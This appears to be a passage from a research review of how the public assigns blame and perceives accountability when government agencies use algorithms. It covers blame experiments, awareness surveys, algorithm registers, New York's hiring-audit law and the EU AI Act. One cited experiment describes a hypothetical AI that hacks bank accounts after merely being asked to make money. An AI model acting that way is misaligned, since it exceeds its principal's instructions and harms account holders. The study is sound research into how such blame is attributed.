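Participants who had only one action to choose from felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six, and these three groups did not reliably differ. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions, and ratings of the system's differed only between participants with one action and those with six. So overseers who felt less responsible did not clearly hold the developer more responsible.

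People felt about as responsible with two options as with six, although no option could have prevented the last crash. An agency could exploit this by letting its reviewer choose between confirming a refusal and sending it to a colleague who sees the same wrong figure. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that the law should not count them as oversight.

Lack of choice may not explain the whole effect. The AI always left the correct action available in the first nine rounds, so participants with only one action crashed fewer drones. They may have felt less responsible at the end partly because they had done better until then.

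Participants judged their own responsibility, whereas the public judges an overseer from outside. A claimant who reads that an official reviewed her case doesn't know what options the official had, and may blame the official fully even if the official feels there was no choice. The experiment cannot show this difference. It also left out the overseer's employer, so it doesn't show whether blaming the overseer reduces blame for the organisation.

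### A person paired with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared self-blame with blame by others in four experiments with about 1,800 people from English-speaking countries. Participants read that a two-member team at a bank had made a lending error, in some versions by discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. The text did not indicate which of the two was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between them on a slider from 0 to 100.

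The human got a larger share when the partner was an AI, by between 7 and about 14 points. The fourth experiment asked some participants to imagine that they were the human and others to judge someone else:

| Who judged the human | Partner is an AI | Partner is a colleague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human (imagined) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Working with an AI raised the human's share by about the same amount in both rows. But outsiders assigned the human 8 to 10 points more than people assigned to themselves. This is some evidence that the public would blame the housing official more than she would blame herself.

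In the second experiment, a little under half of the effect was linked to a belief that the AI had less freedom to choose its actions. If that is the main reason, blame should shift towards the AI when it clearly chooses, and other research supports this. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When a user had only asked the AI to make money, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

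Blame for the housing official may therefore depend on whether people think she chose the refusal or merely passed it on, and they can't tell which from the sentence in the letter. People may also care less about the algorithm's part than researchers expect. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) report two preregistered experiments about judges who get advice from an algorithm, using three representative American samples. They tested the concern that the prospect of blame would push officials to follow such advice, and found no support for the effects they had predicted.

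### Adding blame or moving it

When an agency names an overseer, people may hold the overseer responsible as well as the agency, or instead of it. A slider like the one Nyilasy and colleagues used cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because one party's share of responsibility can rise only if another's falls.

In this invented example, people rate the housing agency's responsibility at 5.0 on a seven-point scale and the software firm's at 4.0. The agency then names the official, whose responsibility they rate at 4.5. The table shows two possible results, with each party's share of the total in brackets.

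| | Agency | Firm | Official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody named | 5.0 (56%) | 4.0 (44%) | – |
| Responsibility added | 5.0 (37%) | 4.0 (30%) | 4.5 (33%) |
| Responsibility moved | 3.5 (29%) | 4.0 (33%) | 4.5 (38%) |

In the second row, people hold the agency exactly as responsible as before, yet its share falls from 56% to 37%. A study that reported only shares would wrongly suggest that the official had shielded the agency. The total rises in both cases, from 9.0 to 13.5 or 12.0, mostly because there is one more party to rate, so only the agency's own rating shows whether it has lost any responsibility.

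Carro and Lagnado used separate scales of this kind. When they added the AI's developer to the story, ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. In one version they also added that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised the user's blame. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same.

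These results suggest that people shift some blame to another party when one is involved, even if nothing forces them to. But the comparisons were between separately recruited samples, and the developer had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. A careful official might draw less blame away from her agency than a negligent developer draws away from a user.

Information about how an AI works may have no effect on blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged an AI system, its developers and its users, and blamed each about as much whether or not the system was explainable.

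A November 2026 experiment came closer to the housing case by including the organisation that deploys the AI and the person harmed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each juror divided fault, in percentages, between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked all the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

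Three jurors started with the same division, which gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they ended up far apart:

| | Victim | Company | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company takes all of the AI's fault | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| All three take a proportional share | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Victim and user take more than their share | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The third juror assigned the company less fault than before and the victim more than twice as much. In 73% of the divisions of fault that had included the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. In 27%, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share.

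No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some of these changes may only reflect people reconsidering their first answers. Still, once people accept that they cannot hold the algorithm responsible, some may blame the housing claimant for not checking her tax record.

When blame shifts to an employee, the employer may still be legally liable. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court held the employer liable for both shares, a total of 64%. People may likewise blame the housing official for the refusal but expect the agency to explain it and pay for the harm. If so, researchers who asked only about blame would mistake a division of responsibility within the agency for a loss of accountability.

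To find out whether naming an overseer adds accountability, researchers could tell everyone that a wrong refusal had cost a claimant her home, and vary at random what they read about the review:

- The text mentions no reviewer.
- An official could see the tax records and overturn the refusal.
- An official could see only the software's result and had to confirm it.

Participants would rate, on separate scales, how far the agency, the official, the software firm, the algorithm and the claimant were each to blame, had to explain the refusal and should face consequences. Other participants would answer the questions about explanation and consequences before learning of any harm, to show whether expectations about who should be held accountable change after a failure.

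If mentioning an official left the agency's ratings unchanged, she would be an additional account giver. If it lowered them, she would be shielding the agency. If people blamed an official who had to confirm the refusal as much as one who could have overturned it, she would be in a moral crumple zone. None of these experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026, made this comparison. Carro and Lagnado's results make it likely that some blame would shift, but they don't show how much blame an agency would avoid by naming its own employee.

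## Surveys of what the public knows about oversight

In the experiments, researchers told participants about a reviewer, an audit or an appeal. Surveys can show how many people already know about such oversight, but most measure awareness of algorithms or AI laws. Hardly any measure whether people know who checks the decisions, so awareness of oversight itself is probably lower than these surveys suggest.

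### How little people know

Pittsburgh and the surrounding Allegheny County use algorithms in several services where a mistake can do serious harm, including child welfare, pretrial detention and rehousing. Lin, Schwanke and colleagues (2023), in *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, asked 1,566 residents about these algorithms in April and May 2021, several years after the first came into use. Just 8% said they knew of any algorithm that the city or county used to make or help make decisions, and another 25% were unsure.

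When residents saw a list of such algorithms, however, only 34% said they had heard of none of them. Just over half recognised the smart traffic lights, and 29% recognised a predictive policing tool. Some people may not think of a traffic light as an algorithm until a survey calls it one, and others may tick a name that sounds familiar. The unprompted 8% is probably the better guide to what people have in mind when a decision affects them, since a housing claimant who could pick out a rehousing tool from a list may still not connect it with the refusal of her own claim.

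The sample came from a registry of research volunteers, and only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population, but volunteers may still be better informed than other residents, in which case even the 8% figure is too high.

Newer surveys asked about other things. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a University of Melbourne team's survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI laws and many other topics. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a survey of 1,001 people by the polling firm Forsa for the TÜV Association, a German inspection and certification body. The survey probably dates from December 2024, since BigData-Insider's *TÜV-Verband e.V* lists an item by the association on low confidence in AI policy dated 27 December that year. The two most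 recent surveys are a poll of 1,000 UK adults conducted for a software company, reported in Appian's *Is UK Public Sector Maximising the Impact of AI?* (2026), and the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), which had 2,010 respondents.

| Where | When | What people knew of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegheny County | April–May 2021 | Any algorithm the city or county used | 8% |
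| 47 countries | November 2024–January 2025 | Any AI law, regulation or policy in their country | 17% |
| Germany | About December 2024 | The EU's AI Act | 28% |
| Australia | January 2026 | The AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan | 9% |
| UK | Published February 2026 | One way the public sector uses AI | 25% |

The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend. The closest comparison is in Australia, where KPMG (2025) found that 10% of people knew of any AI rules in their country. A year later, 9% had heard of the two new initiatives, so government announcements had evidently not reached many people.

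People can also have heard of a law while knowing little about it. In the Australian survey, people first answered a question about whether they had noticed the government announcing plans or actions on AI, with no examples given. Only 86 of 2,010 people (4%) said yes, and 37% of those 86 could not say what the announcement was. About a quarter of the 86 mentioned rules, safety standards or oversight, which is about 22 people, or 1% of everyone surveyed.

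Awareness varies widely between countries and groups. In the 47-country survey, it ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. In Australia, 17% of people under 30 had heard of the institute or the plan, compared with 2% of those aged 60 or over.

Contact with an agency seems to matter too. Allegheny residents who had dealt with local government services were 2.8 times as likely as others to know of an algorithm. For public housing, people who had dealt with the service were 14.6 times as likely as others to know of a relevant algorithm. A ratio that large usually means very few people in the comparison group knew of one, but it suggests that figures for the general public understate what housing claimants know.

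### Opinions without knowledge

People who know nothing about oversight still have views on whether there is enough of it. The Allegheny survey is one of the few with a direct question about accountability. More than half of respondents disagreed that there was enough accountability over the city's and the county's use of algorithms, and more than 40% thought there was too little oversight. Only 8% definitely knew of an algorithm, so at least four in ten respondents must have found accountability lacking without definitely knowing of one.

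In the 47-country survey, by contrast, an average of 43% of respondents agreed that the rules and safeguards on AI were sufficient, but only 17% knew of any. At least 26% therefore thought the rules were sufficient without knowing of any.

Before she opens the agency's letter, the housing claimant therefore probably has an opinion about whether the agency answers to anyone, and that opinion may come more from her general view of government than from any safeguard. In the German survey, 68% had little or no confidence that policy would limit the harms of AI. Because so few people knew about the main law, The Decoder attributes this to a general distrust of political decisions. The survey asked only two questions, so it can't confirm that explanation.

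### Strong laws and sceptical citizens

Accountability laws might improve people's opinion of government even if nobody can name them, because officials who have to answer questions may behave differently and citizens may notice. *Does Transparency Reach Citizens?* (2025) looked for this effect in 28 European countries. It matched five indicators of each country's accountability mechanisms with individual answers to the European Social Survey about how transparent people think their government is. The indicators came from EuroPAM, a dataset of assessments of efforts to make public administration transparent and officials accountable, both in law and in practice.

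The researchers controlled for respondents' socio-demographic characteristics and found that the scope of a country's accountability mechanisms did not predict how transparent its citizens thought the government was, although they had expected it to. They conclude that legal, practical and perceived transparency are separate things. For example, a country can score well for having a freedom-of-information law while its ministries answer requests late and most people never make one.

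The result is less decisive than the size of the European Social Survey suggests, because the comparison of laws covered only 28 countries. With 28 cases, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting one only if the true correlation is around 0.5 or higher. The analysis could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit.

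Controlling for respondents' characteristics also doesn't account for differences between countries. A government may pass strict laws after a corruption scandal has left its citizens cynical, and that cynicism would hide any good the laws did. The study was also about government in general, and it measured perceived transparency rather than perceived accountability. A citizen who learns of a strong anti-corruption court may come to believe that officials will face consequences without feeling that she can see more of what they do.

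Schmidthuber et al. (2020), in *Government Openness and Public Trust*, also matched European Social Survey answers with country data, but found a more favourable result. People in countries that scored higher on an index of open government had more trust in parliament, the police and other public institutions. People's sense that they could influence government partly explained this link. But trust is a different outcome from perceived transparency, and a government that people already trust may find it easier to be open.

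Cross-country studies of trust also disagree with one another. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, describes one that found no relationship between several transparency indicators and trust in government. Another, covering 53 countries, found no overall link, but more transparency was associated with less trust in the less corrupt countries.

Germany allows a rough comparison of views on AI regulation before and after the EU adopted the AI Act. According to KPMG, the share of Germans who thought AI regulation was adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024. The share concerned about the risks of AI rose from 65% to 79% over the same period, so the Act may have kept the fall from being steeper. But about 72% of Germans were unaware of the Act, so it can't have reassured many people directly.

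### When one questionnaire measures everything

Other studies report a strong link between beliefs about oversight and trust. Most rely on structural equation models. Researchers first combine answers to several questions into a score for each belief. They then specify which beliefs they think influence which others, and software estimates the strength of each assumed influence from how people's answers vary together.

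The strongest predictor in KPMG's model of trust in AI systems was a combination of two beliefs, that current safeguards are sufficient and that organisations will use AI in the public's interest.

| What people believe or know | Link with trust in AI |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards suffice and organisations can be relied on | 0.62 |
| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| They understand AI or have had training in it | 0.11 |
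| AI carries risks | -0.08 |

The first figure means roughly that someone one standard deviation above average in that belief scores 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, if the other three are equal. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which sounds like strong evidence that oversight builds trust.

However, the researchers chose the direction of the arrows. People who already trust AI may assume that someone regulates it, and a model with that arrow reversed might fit the answers about as well. Some of the questions also overlap. One of the four statements about safeguards is "There are enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable with the use of AI", and agreeing with that is close to saying that you trust AI.

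A further problem, which researchers call common-source bias, arises because the same person answers both sets of questions. Cheerful people tend to give favourable answers about everything, and gloomy people do the opposite. Suppose, with invented figures, that general optimism accounts for 30% of the variation in answers about safeguards and 30% of the variation in answers about trust, and that the answers have nothing else in common. They will still correlate:

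√0.3 × √0.3 = 0.3

In a survey of 500 people, a correlation above about 0.09 is statistically significant, so the researchers would report a clear link where there was none. A larger sample would not help, because it would give a more precise estimate of the same biased figure.

KPMG found a correlation of 0.67 between trust and the belief that AI regulation is adequate. Removing the effect of optimism in this example would reduce it to about 0.53. Optimism that affects both answers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, but it could inflate it considerably. It is also still possible that trust leads people to believe regulation is adequate, rather than the reverse.

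Even a perfectly measured link between trust and the belief that safeguards are sufficient would show little about the effect of awareness. The model measures that belief, and most respondents did not know of any safeguards. The belief may well matter a great deal for trust but barely change when people are told about a safeguard.

Shin's studies of how users see the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms have the same problem when they measure users' ratings of an algorithm and their trust in it with a single questionnaire. A user who likes a news site's recommendations may call its algorithm both accountable and trustworthy for that reason, without thinking of anyone who would have to explain its decisions.

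In *Algorithmic Awareness and Digital Responsibility*, Gombar and Boban (2026) surveyed 508 users of digital platforms in Croatia and analysed the answers with a variant of structural equation modelling. Users who were more aware of algorithms saw more risk and trusted platforms less. In KPMG's model, by contrast, people who knew more about AI trusted it slightly more.

The two studies probably measured different kinds of knowledge. KPMG's measure includes training in AI and confidence in using it, which people who like the technology tend to acquire. The Croatian study measured how aware people are of what algorithms do on platforms, and someone who has noticed how a feed influences them may well be warier of it. Optimism probably doesn't explain the Croatian result, since it would tend to raise both awareness and trust. A suspicious temperament could, by making people look harder for algorithms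 and trust platforms less. The Croatian study also had no questions about oversight, so it gives no reason to think that knowing about a safeguard would lower trust.

### Transparency and trust with the bias removed

Ripamonti's review collected 46 studies, published by July 2021, of whether government transparency affects citizens' trust. In 20 of them, the measures of transparency and trust came from the same source, such as a single questionnaire, which can bias the results. Only one of the 20 took steps to deal with this bias, so he set the other 19 aside and compared the remaining 27 by study design.

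| Effect of transparency on trust | Same source, bias not addressed (19) | Other observational studies (13) | Experiments (14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | About 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | About 2, mixed or none | 4 | 4 |
| None | – | 1 | 2 |
| Negative | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In this table, observational studies that avoided the bias by taking the two measures from separate sources found positive effects about as often as experiments did, in a little over a third of cases. This removes most of the contrast that researchers often draw between encouraging observational studies and discouraging experiments. The count ignores the size of the effects and the quality of the studies, but the gap between 90% and 38% is hard to attribute to chance.

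Two of the American experiments come close to testing the effect of knowing about an accountability mechanism. Researchers told people about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. This slightly lowered trust in government in one experiment and made no difference in the other. Learning about such a law may remind people that officials would otherwise keep things hidden.

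Personal information did better. Ripamonti describes a 2010 study in which Americans who received statements of their Social Security pensions by post knew more about the system and were more confident that their benefits would be there when they retired. People have a reason to read a statement about their own pension, which they lack with a general notice. The statement also contains good news for most people, unlike a refusal of housing support.

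An average can also hide opposite effects. In an Irish experiment, detailed information about the government's handling of the pandemic raised trust among people who already trusted the government and lowered it among those who did not. If news of oversight works the same way, a survey could show no change in average trust even though opinion had become more divided.

### What people say they want

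Nearly every poll finds that people want oversight. In the 47-country survey, 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards. This held across different safeguards, as 84% said the same of letting humans correct or challenge the output, 82% of making clear who is accountable, and 74% of assurance by an independent third party.

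Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, found that people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States were similarly unselective about which AI systems to regulate. Their 1,421 participants judged 48 systems, including some that the Act prohibits and some that it leaves almost unregulated. They thought all 48 posed a moderate risk and needed regulation, but mostly did not want to ban any of them. People who want rules for everything may be expressing unease about AI more than a considered view of which rules would help.

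When polled about particular arrangements, people usually favour having a human involved. In *Citizens Around the World Are Ready for AI-Powered Public Services* (2026), a survey by the consultancy BCG, nearly two-thirds of respondents across 44 countries wanted human oversight of public services that use AI.

Public sector workers seem less concerned than citizens about a lack of human oversight. In Appian's poll, 67% of them were comfortable with an AI selecting cases for tax or benefits checks without human oversight, compared with 40% of citizens. Appian is a software company, so it has an interest in how governments adopt AI.

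In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey charted by the Lisbon Council (2026), 66% of parents in the EU strongly supported corporate accountability for AI, a higher share than for any other policy. Since 2022, the global survey data in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) have included demand for disclosure of AI use. According to a report covered in Hale's *Citizens want the benefits of AI* (2026), the public want more insight into how governments use AI. Lima and colleagues cite international research by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which people were more concerned than excited about AI and wanted higher safety standards.

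None of this shows that people who learn of oversight will judge a decision differently. When people agree that a safeguard would raise their trust, they are making a prediction, and an easy one to make. Suppose the housing claimant tells a pollster that she wants an official to review every refusal. If she has always assumed that one does, she learns nothing new from the agency's letter. If she wants a review because she distrusts the agency, she may not believe the letter. Or she may consider a review the minimum an agency should do, and give it no credit for having one.

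Experiments confirm that such predictions are unreliable. In KPMG's survey, 74% of respondents said independent assurance would make them more willing to trust an AI system. But an external audit did worse than a simple notice in Martin and Waldman's plainest company cases, and the trust seals that Wischnewski and colleagues tested generally had no effect. The order of preference in polls does seem roughly right, since the American job seekers also valued a human decision-maker far more than a bias audit.

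The Australian survey came closest to informing people and then asking for their judgement. After reading a description of the AI Safety Institute, 57% expected it to be effective and 24% did not. But the description said the institute would help "keep people safe from AI" and support fair and responsible use, and there was no comparison group that judged the government's approach without reading it. The campaign that commissioned the survey treats the result as a sign that more communication would build trust. It could equally mean that people briefly give an institution the benefit of the doubt when it is described favourably.

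In August 2026, Pew found that 53% of US adults felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). This finding is hard to interpret because some of these people may have no say, while others may have a right to object that nobody has told them about. More disclosure would help only the second group.

### From the people told to the public as a whole

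Low awareness limits how far any safeguard can change public opinion, even one that persuades everybody who hears of it. Take the gain of about 8 points from an appeal in one of Martin and Waldman's surveys, on a scale from -100 to +100. If news of an appeal reached 8% of the public, as knowledge of local algorithms did in Allegheny County, and left everyone else's opinion unchanged, the public average would rise by:

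8 × 0.08 = 0.64 points

If awareness were 28%, the share of people in Germany who had heard of the AI Act, the rise would be 2.2 points. If it were 1%, the share of Australians who recalled something about AI rules or oversight without a prompt, the rise would be less than 0.1 points.

An ordinary survey could not detect a change of 0.64 points. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 50 points, which is a guess, the difference between two surveys of 1,500 people each would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Researchers would need roughly 96,000 people in each survey to have a good chance of detecting the change. A national survey could therefore show no improvement after a new oversight law even if the law reassured everyone who knew about it. This dilution may also partly explain why accountability mechanisms did not predict perceived transparency across the 28 countries.

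The average among claimants, however, matters more to the housing agency than the average among all adults. Suppose claimants make up 2% of adults and half of them read the line about an appeal. The average would rise by a worthwhile 4 points among claimants but by only 0.08 points among all adults. Surveys of people who have recently received a decision would be far more informative than another poll of the general public.

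The calculation assumes that people who hear of oversight in ordinary life react like participants who read a neutral sentence about it. In Allegheny County, 48% of those who had heard of public algorithms had learned of them from the news, and 24% because an algorithm had affected them or someone they knew. News coverage often starts with a failure. Someone may first hear of an ombudsman because an algorithm has wrongly cut off hundreds of families. She then learns about the ombudsman and the harm together, and the effect on her opinion of the agency could be well below 8 points, or negative.

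## Public registers, notices and laws in use

The housing agency could disclose its algorithm in a public register, without writing to anyone. Several governments now run such registers. New York City requires employers to publish audits of hiring software, and an EU law will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system helps make decisions about them. Hardly anyone has measured whether these disclosures change perceived accountability. Most of the evidence is about earlier steps, such as whether the oversight exists and whether anyone could notice it.

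### Registers and their readers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and the Netherlands added a national one in December 2022. The UK publishes records in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central government bodies now have to use.

Das and Guha compared registers and similar lists covering 72 countries in June and July 2026 (*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, 2026). The table shows their counts for three countries. The older figures come from Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) for the Netherlands, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) for the UK, and Das, Vashistha and colleagues' *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) for the US.

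| Register | Earlier entries | Latest entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 1,034 (July 2025) | 1,507 (summer 2026) |
| UK | 59 (May 2025) | 133 (summer 2026) |
| US federal government | 2,133 (2024 release) | 3,611 (2025 release) |

Amsterdam had 69 entries in the Dutch register in June 2026, more than any other city.

In December 2024, the campaign group Open State (2024) estimated that the Dutch register listed about 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. The register has grown since, but nowhere near fiftyfold, so most are probably still missing unless the estimate was far too low. Privacy Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports that the Dutch data protection authority wants to make registration compulsory. Until registration is compulsory, a claimant who finds no entry for the housing agency can't conclude that the agency uses no algorithm.

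*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes earlier research that found the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A resident who browsed either register might have concluded that the city used algorithms only for harmless tasks.

Few Dutch residents browse the national register. In the 2022–23 parliamentary year, a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it had about 400 visitors a week. Even if each of the roughly 20,800 visits a year had come from a different resident, the register would have reached about one person in 850, and some visitors were presumably officials, journalists and researchers. The figure is old and excludes separate registers such as Amsterdam's, but far more people would have to visit a register before reading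 it could noticeably change public opinion.

The British evidence is similar. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the government in which members of the public discussed algorithmic transparency, found that the subject engages people very little and that a transparency standard might slightly raise understanding and trust. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that in March 2026 the service analysed published records to evaluate how well they increase public understanding and trust, but it gives no result. Such an analysis can show whether the records are readable, but researchers would have to question people to learn whether the records changed their minds.

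Someone who does find the right entry will rarely learn how to challenge a decision. Das and Guha sorted the registers' fields into 23 types. Every register gave the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, but only the American one had a field for appeals, and agencies often left it empty. Only two registers had a field for risks, and only two had one for outside evaluation. In Bovens's terms, most registers identify an account giver but not a forum.

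Experts might use a register on the public's behalf. Dutch regulators and campaign groups are well placed to do so, but they told the researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use, according to Peljto and colleagues. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, also found that the Dutch register has a benefit even if nobody reads it. Filling in an entry makes civil servants consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen therefore calls the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". While completing the form, the housing agency might discover that its official cannot see the tax records, and then give her access. The claimant would be better protected but would not think the agency any more accountable.

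### Canada's first register

Canada published its first federal register of AI uses in November 2025. The minister responsible called it an important step in building public trust (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. They counted what each entry reported about users, data, developers and status, then coded the descriptions under three headings: the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the discretion of the people who use it. One researcher did the first coding, and all four settled disagreements by discussion. They also treated omissions as findings, so their counts are more reliable than their interpretations.

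The entries describe the technology in some detail. Agencies built about 43% of the systems themselves and got 38% from outside suppliers, most often Microsoft. About 21% of the systems use personal information, and 24% of entries don't specify their data. But the entries rarely explain how agencies train staff to use a system, how staff should handle uncertain results or how free they are to disagree with it.

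Canada's border agency uses a search tool to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. The register does not list Chinook, software that Canada uses to process visa applications, under that name.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees, which makes some of the omissions less serious, since a tool that helps a civil servant draft a memo doesn't need an appeal process. But officers can also use internal tools to make decisions about members of the public, so classifying systems by user doesn't show which ones affect people outside government.

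The form partly explains the missing information. It has fields for such things as a system's purpose, status, capabilities, data and supplier, but none specifically for appeals, staff training or human review. An agency could fill in every field honestly without telling readers whether anyone checks the system's output.

The researchers fear that such a register will appear to steady public trust while eroding it over time. People may take the list as proof of accountability, then find that it doesn't help them understand or contest a decision. In Henning and Langenbach's letters, even an empty reference to "the applicable regulations" made a refusal seem fairer, which gives some support to the idea that a register could reassure people. But nobody asked Canadians what they thought before and after the launch. If as few people read this register as read the Dutch one, any false reassurance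 would have to come mainly from announcements about it.

The criticism may also lead to changes. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, writes that the government released the first version as a starting point for consultation. The government planned to publish a second version by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026).

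### Reclassified systems in the United States

The American inventory has the field for appeals that other registers lack, but whether an agency has to fill it in depends on how the agency itself classifies the system. *Palimpsestic Accountability* matched entries for the same systems across three annual releases of the inventory. In 2024, agencies classed 272 of these systems as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, they placed 44 of the 272 outside a new category called "high-impact", so they no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. For most of the 44, the agencies gave no reason or only a stock sentence.

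Someone who compared the two releases could not tell whether an appeal no longer existed or just no longer had to be reported, and someone who read only the newer one would not know that anything had changed. The inventory has no permanent identifiers, so even the researchers needed software to propose many of the matches, and one of them then checked the most likely pairs.

### New York's hiring audits

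New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is a stronger measure because it requires an independent audit. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have had the software audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is:

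30 / 40 = 0.75

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* notes that the law imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer could therefore publish a ratio that shows a severe disparity and still comply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process. The city can fine an employer for not publishing, but other laws and forums have to deal with the discrimination itself.

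In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software, and employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Like the investigators, a job seeker who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer screens every application by hand or is hiding its software.

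In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. Penalties for a first violation start at $500, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes, so an employer risked little even if the city caught it.

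New Yorkers who had heard only that the law exists would probably have thought employers more accountable than they were. Anyone who had also heard about the Comptroller's audit would know that enforcement was weak, but that someone checks the enforcers, as Laux recommends. Most applicants knew about neither the law nor the audit. According to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), they often don't know that AI is screening them.

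### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make notices much more common. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. An organisation that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. They can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

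The organisation has to tell people about the system, but it doesn't have to tell them who oversees it. A minimal notice therefore gives people who hadn't known about the algorithm a reason to worry, without the reassurance of knowing who oversees it. An organisation could avoid this by also naming the reviewer and saying where to complain.

Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements come much closer to a real review than the sentence in the housing letter does.

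The Act also sets up a public EU database of high-risk systems, but Peljto and colleagues point out that those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public can't see. Asylum seekers will therefore be able to look up less about the systems used on them than job applicants will.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet, so public opinion cannot reflect experience of them. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

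The housing claimant may never receive such a notice, because the Act's definition of AI may exclude software that only applies rules written by people, such as checking an income against a limit. Peljto and colleagues cite a warning that simple eligibility algorithms could fall outside both the Act and any register that copies its definition, even though they can do serious harm.

### Whether human review works

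The AI Act and many other laws rely on human reviewers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some protect officials' discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws. First, most research shows that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. They rely too much on the algorithm and often fail to recognise its mistakes. Second, letting governments use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person signs off the result therefore makes the algorithm seem legitimate without fixing it, and shifts the blame for errors to junior staff. The housing agency could comply on paper with a ban on solely automated refusals by having an official confirm each one.

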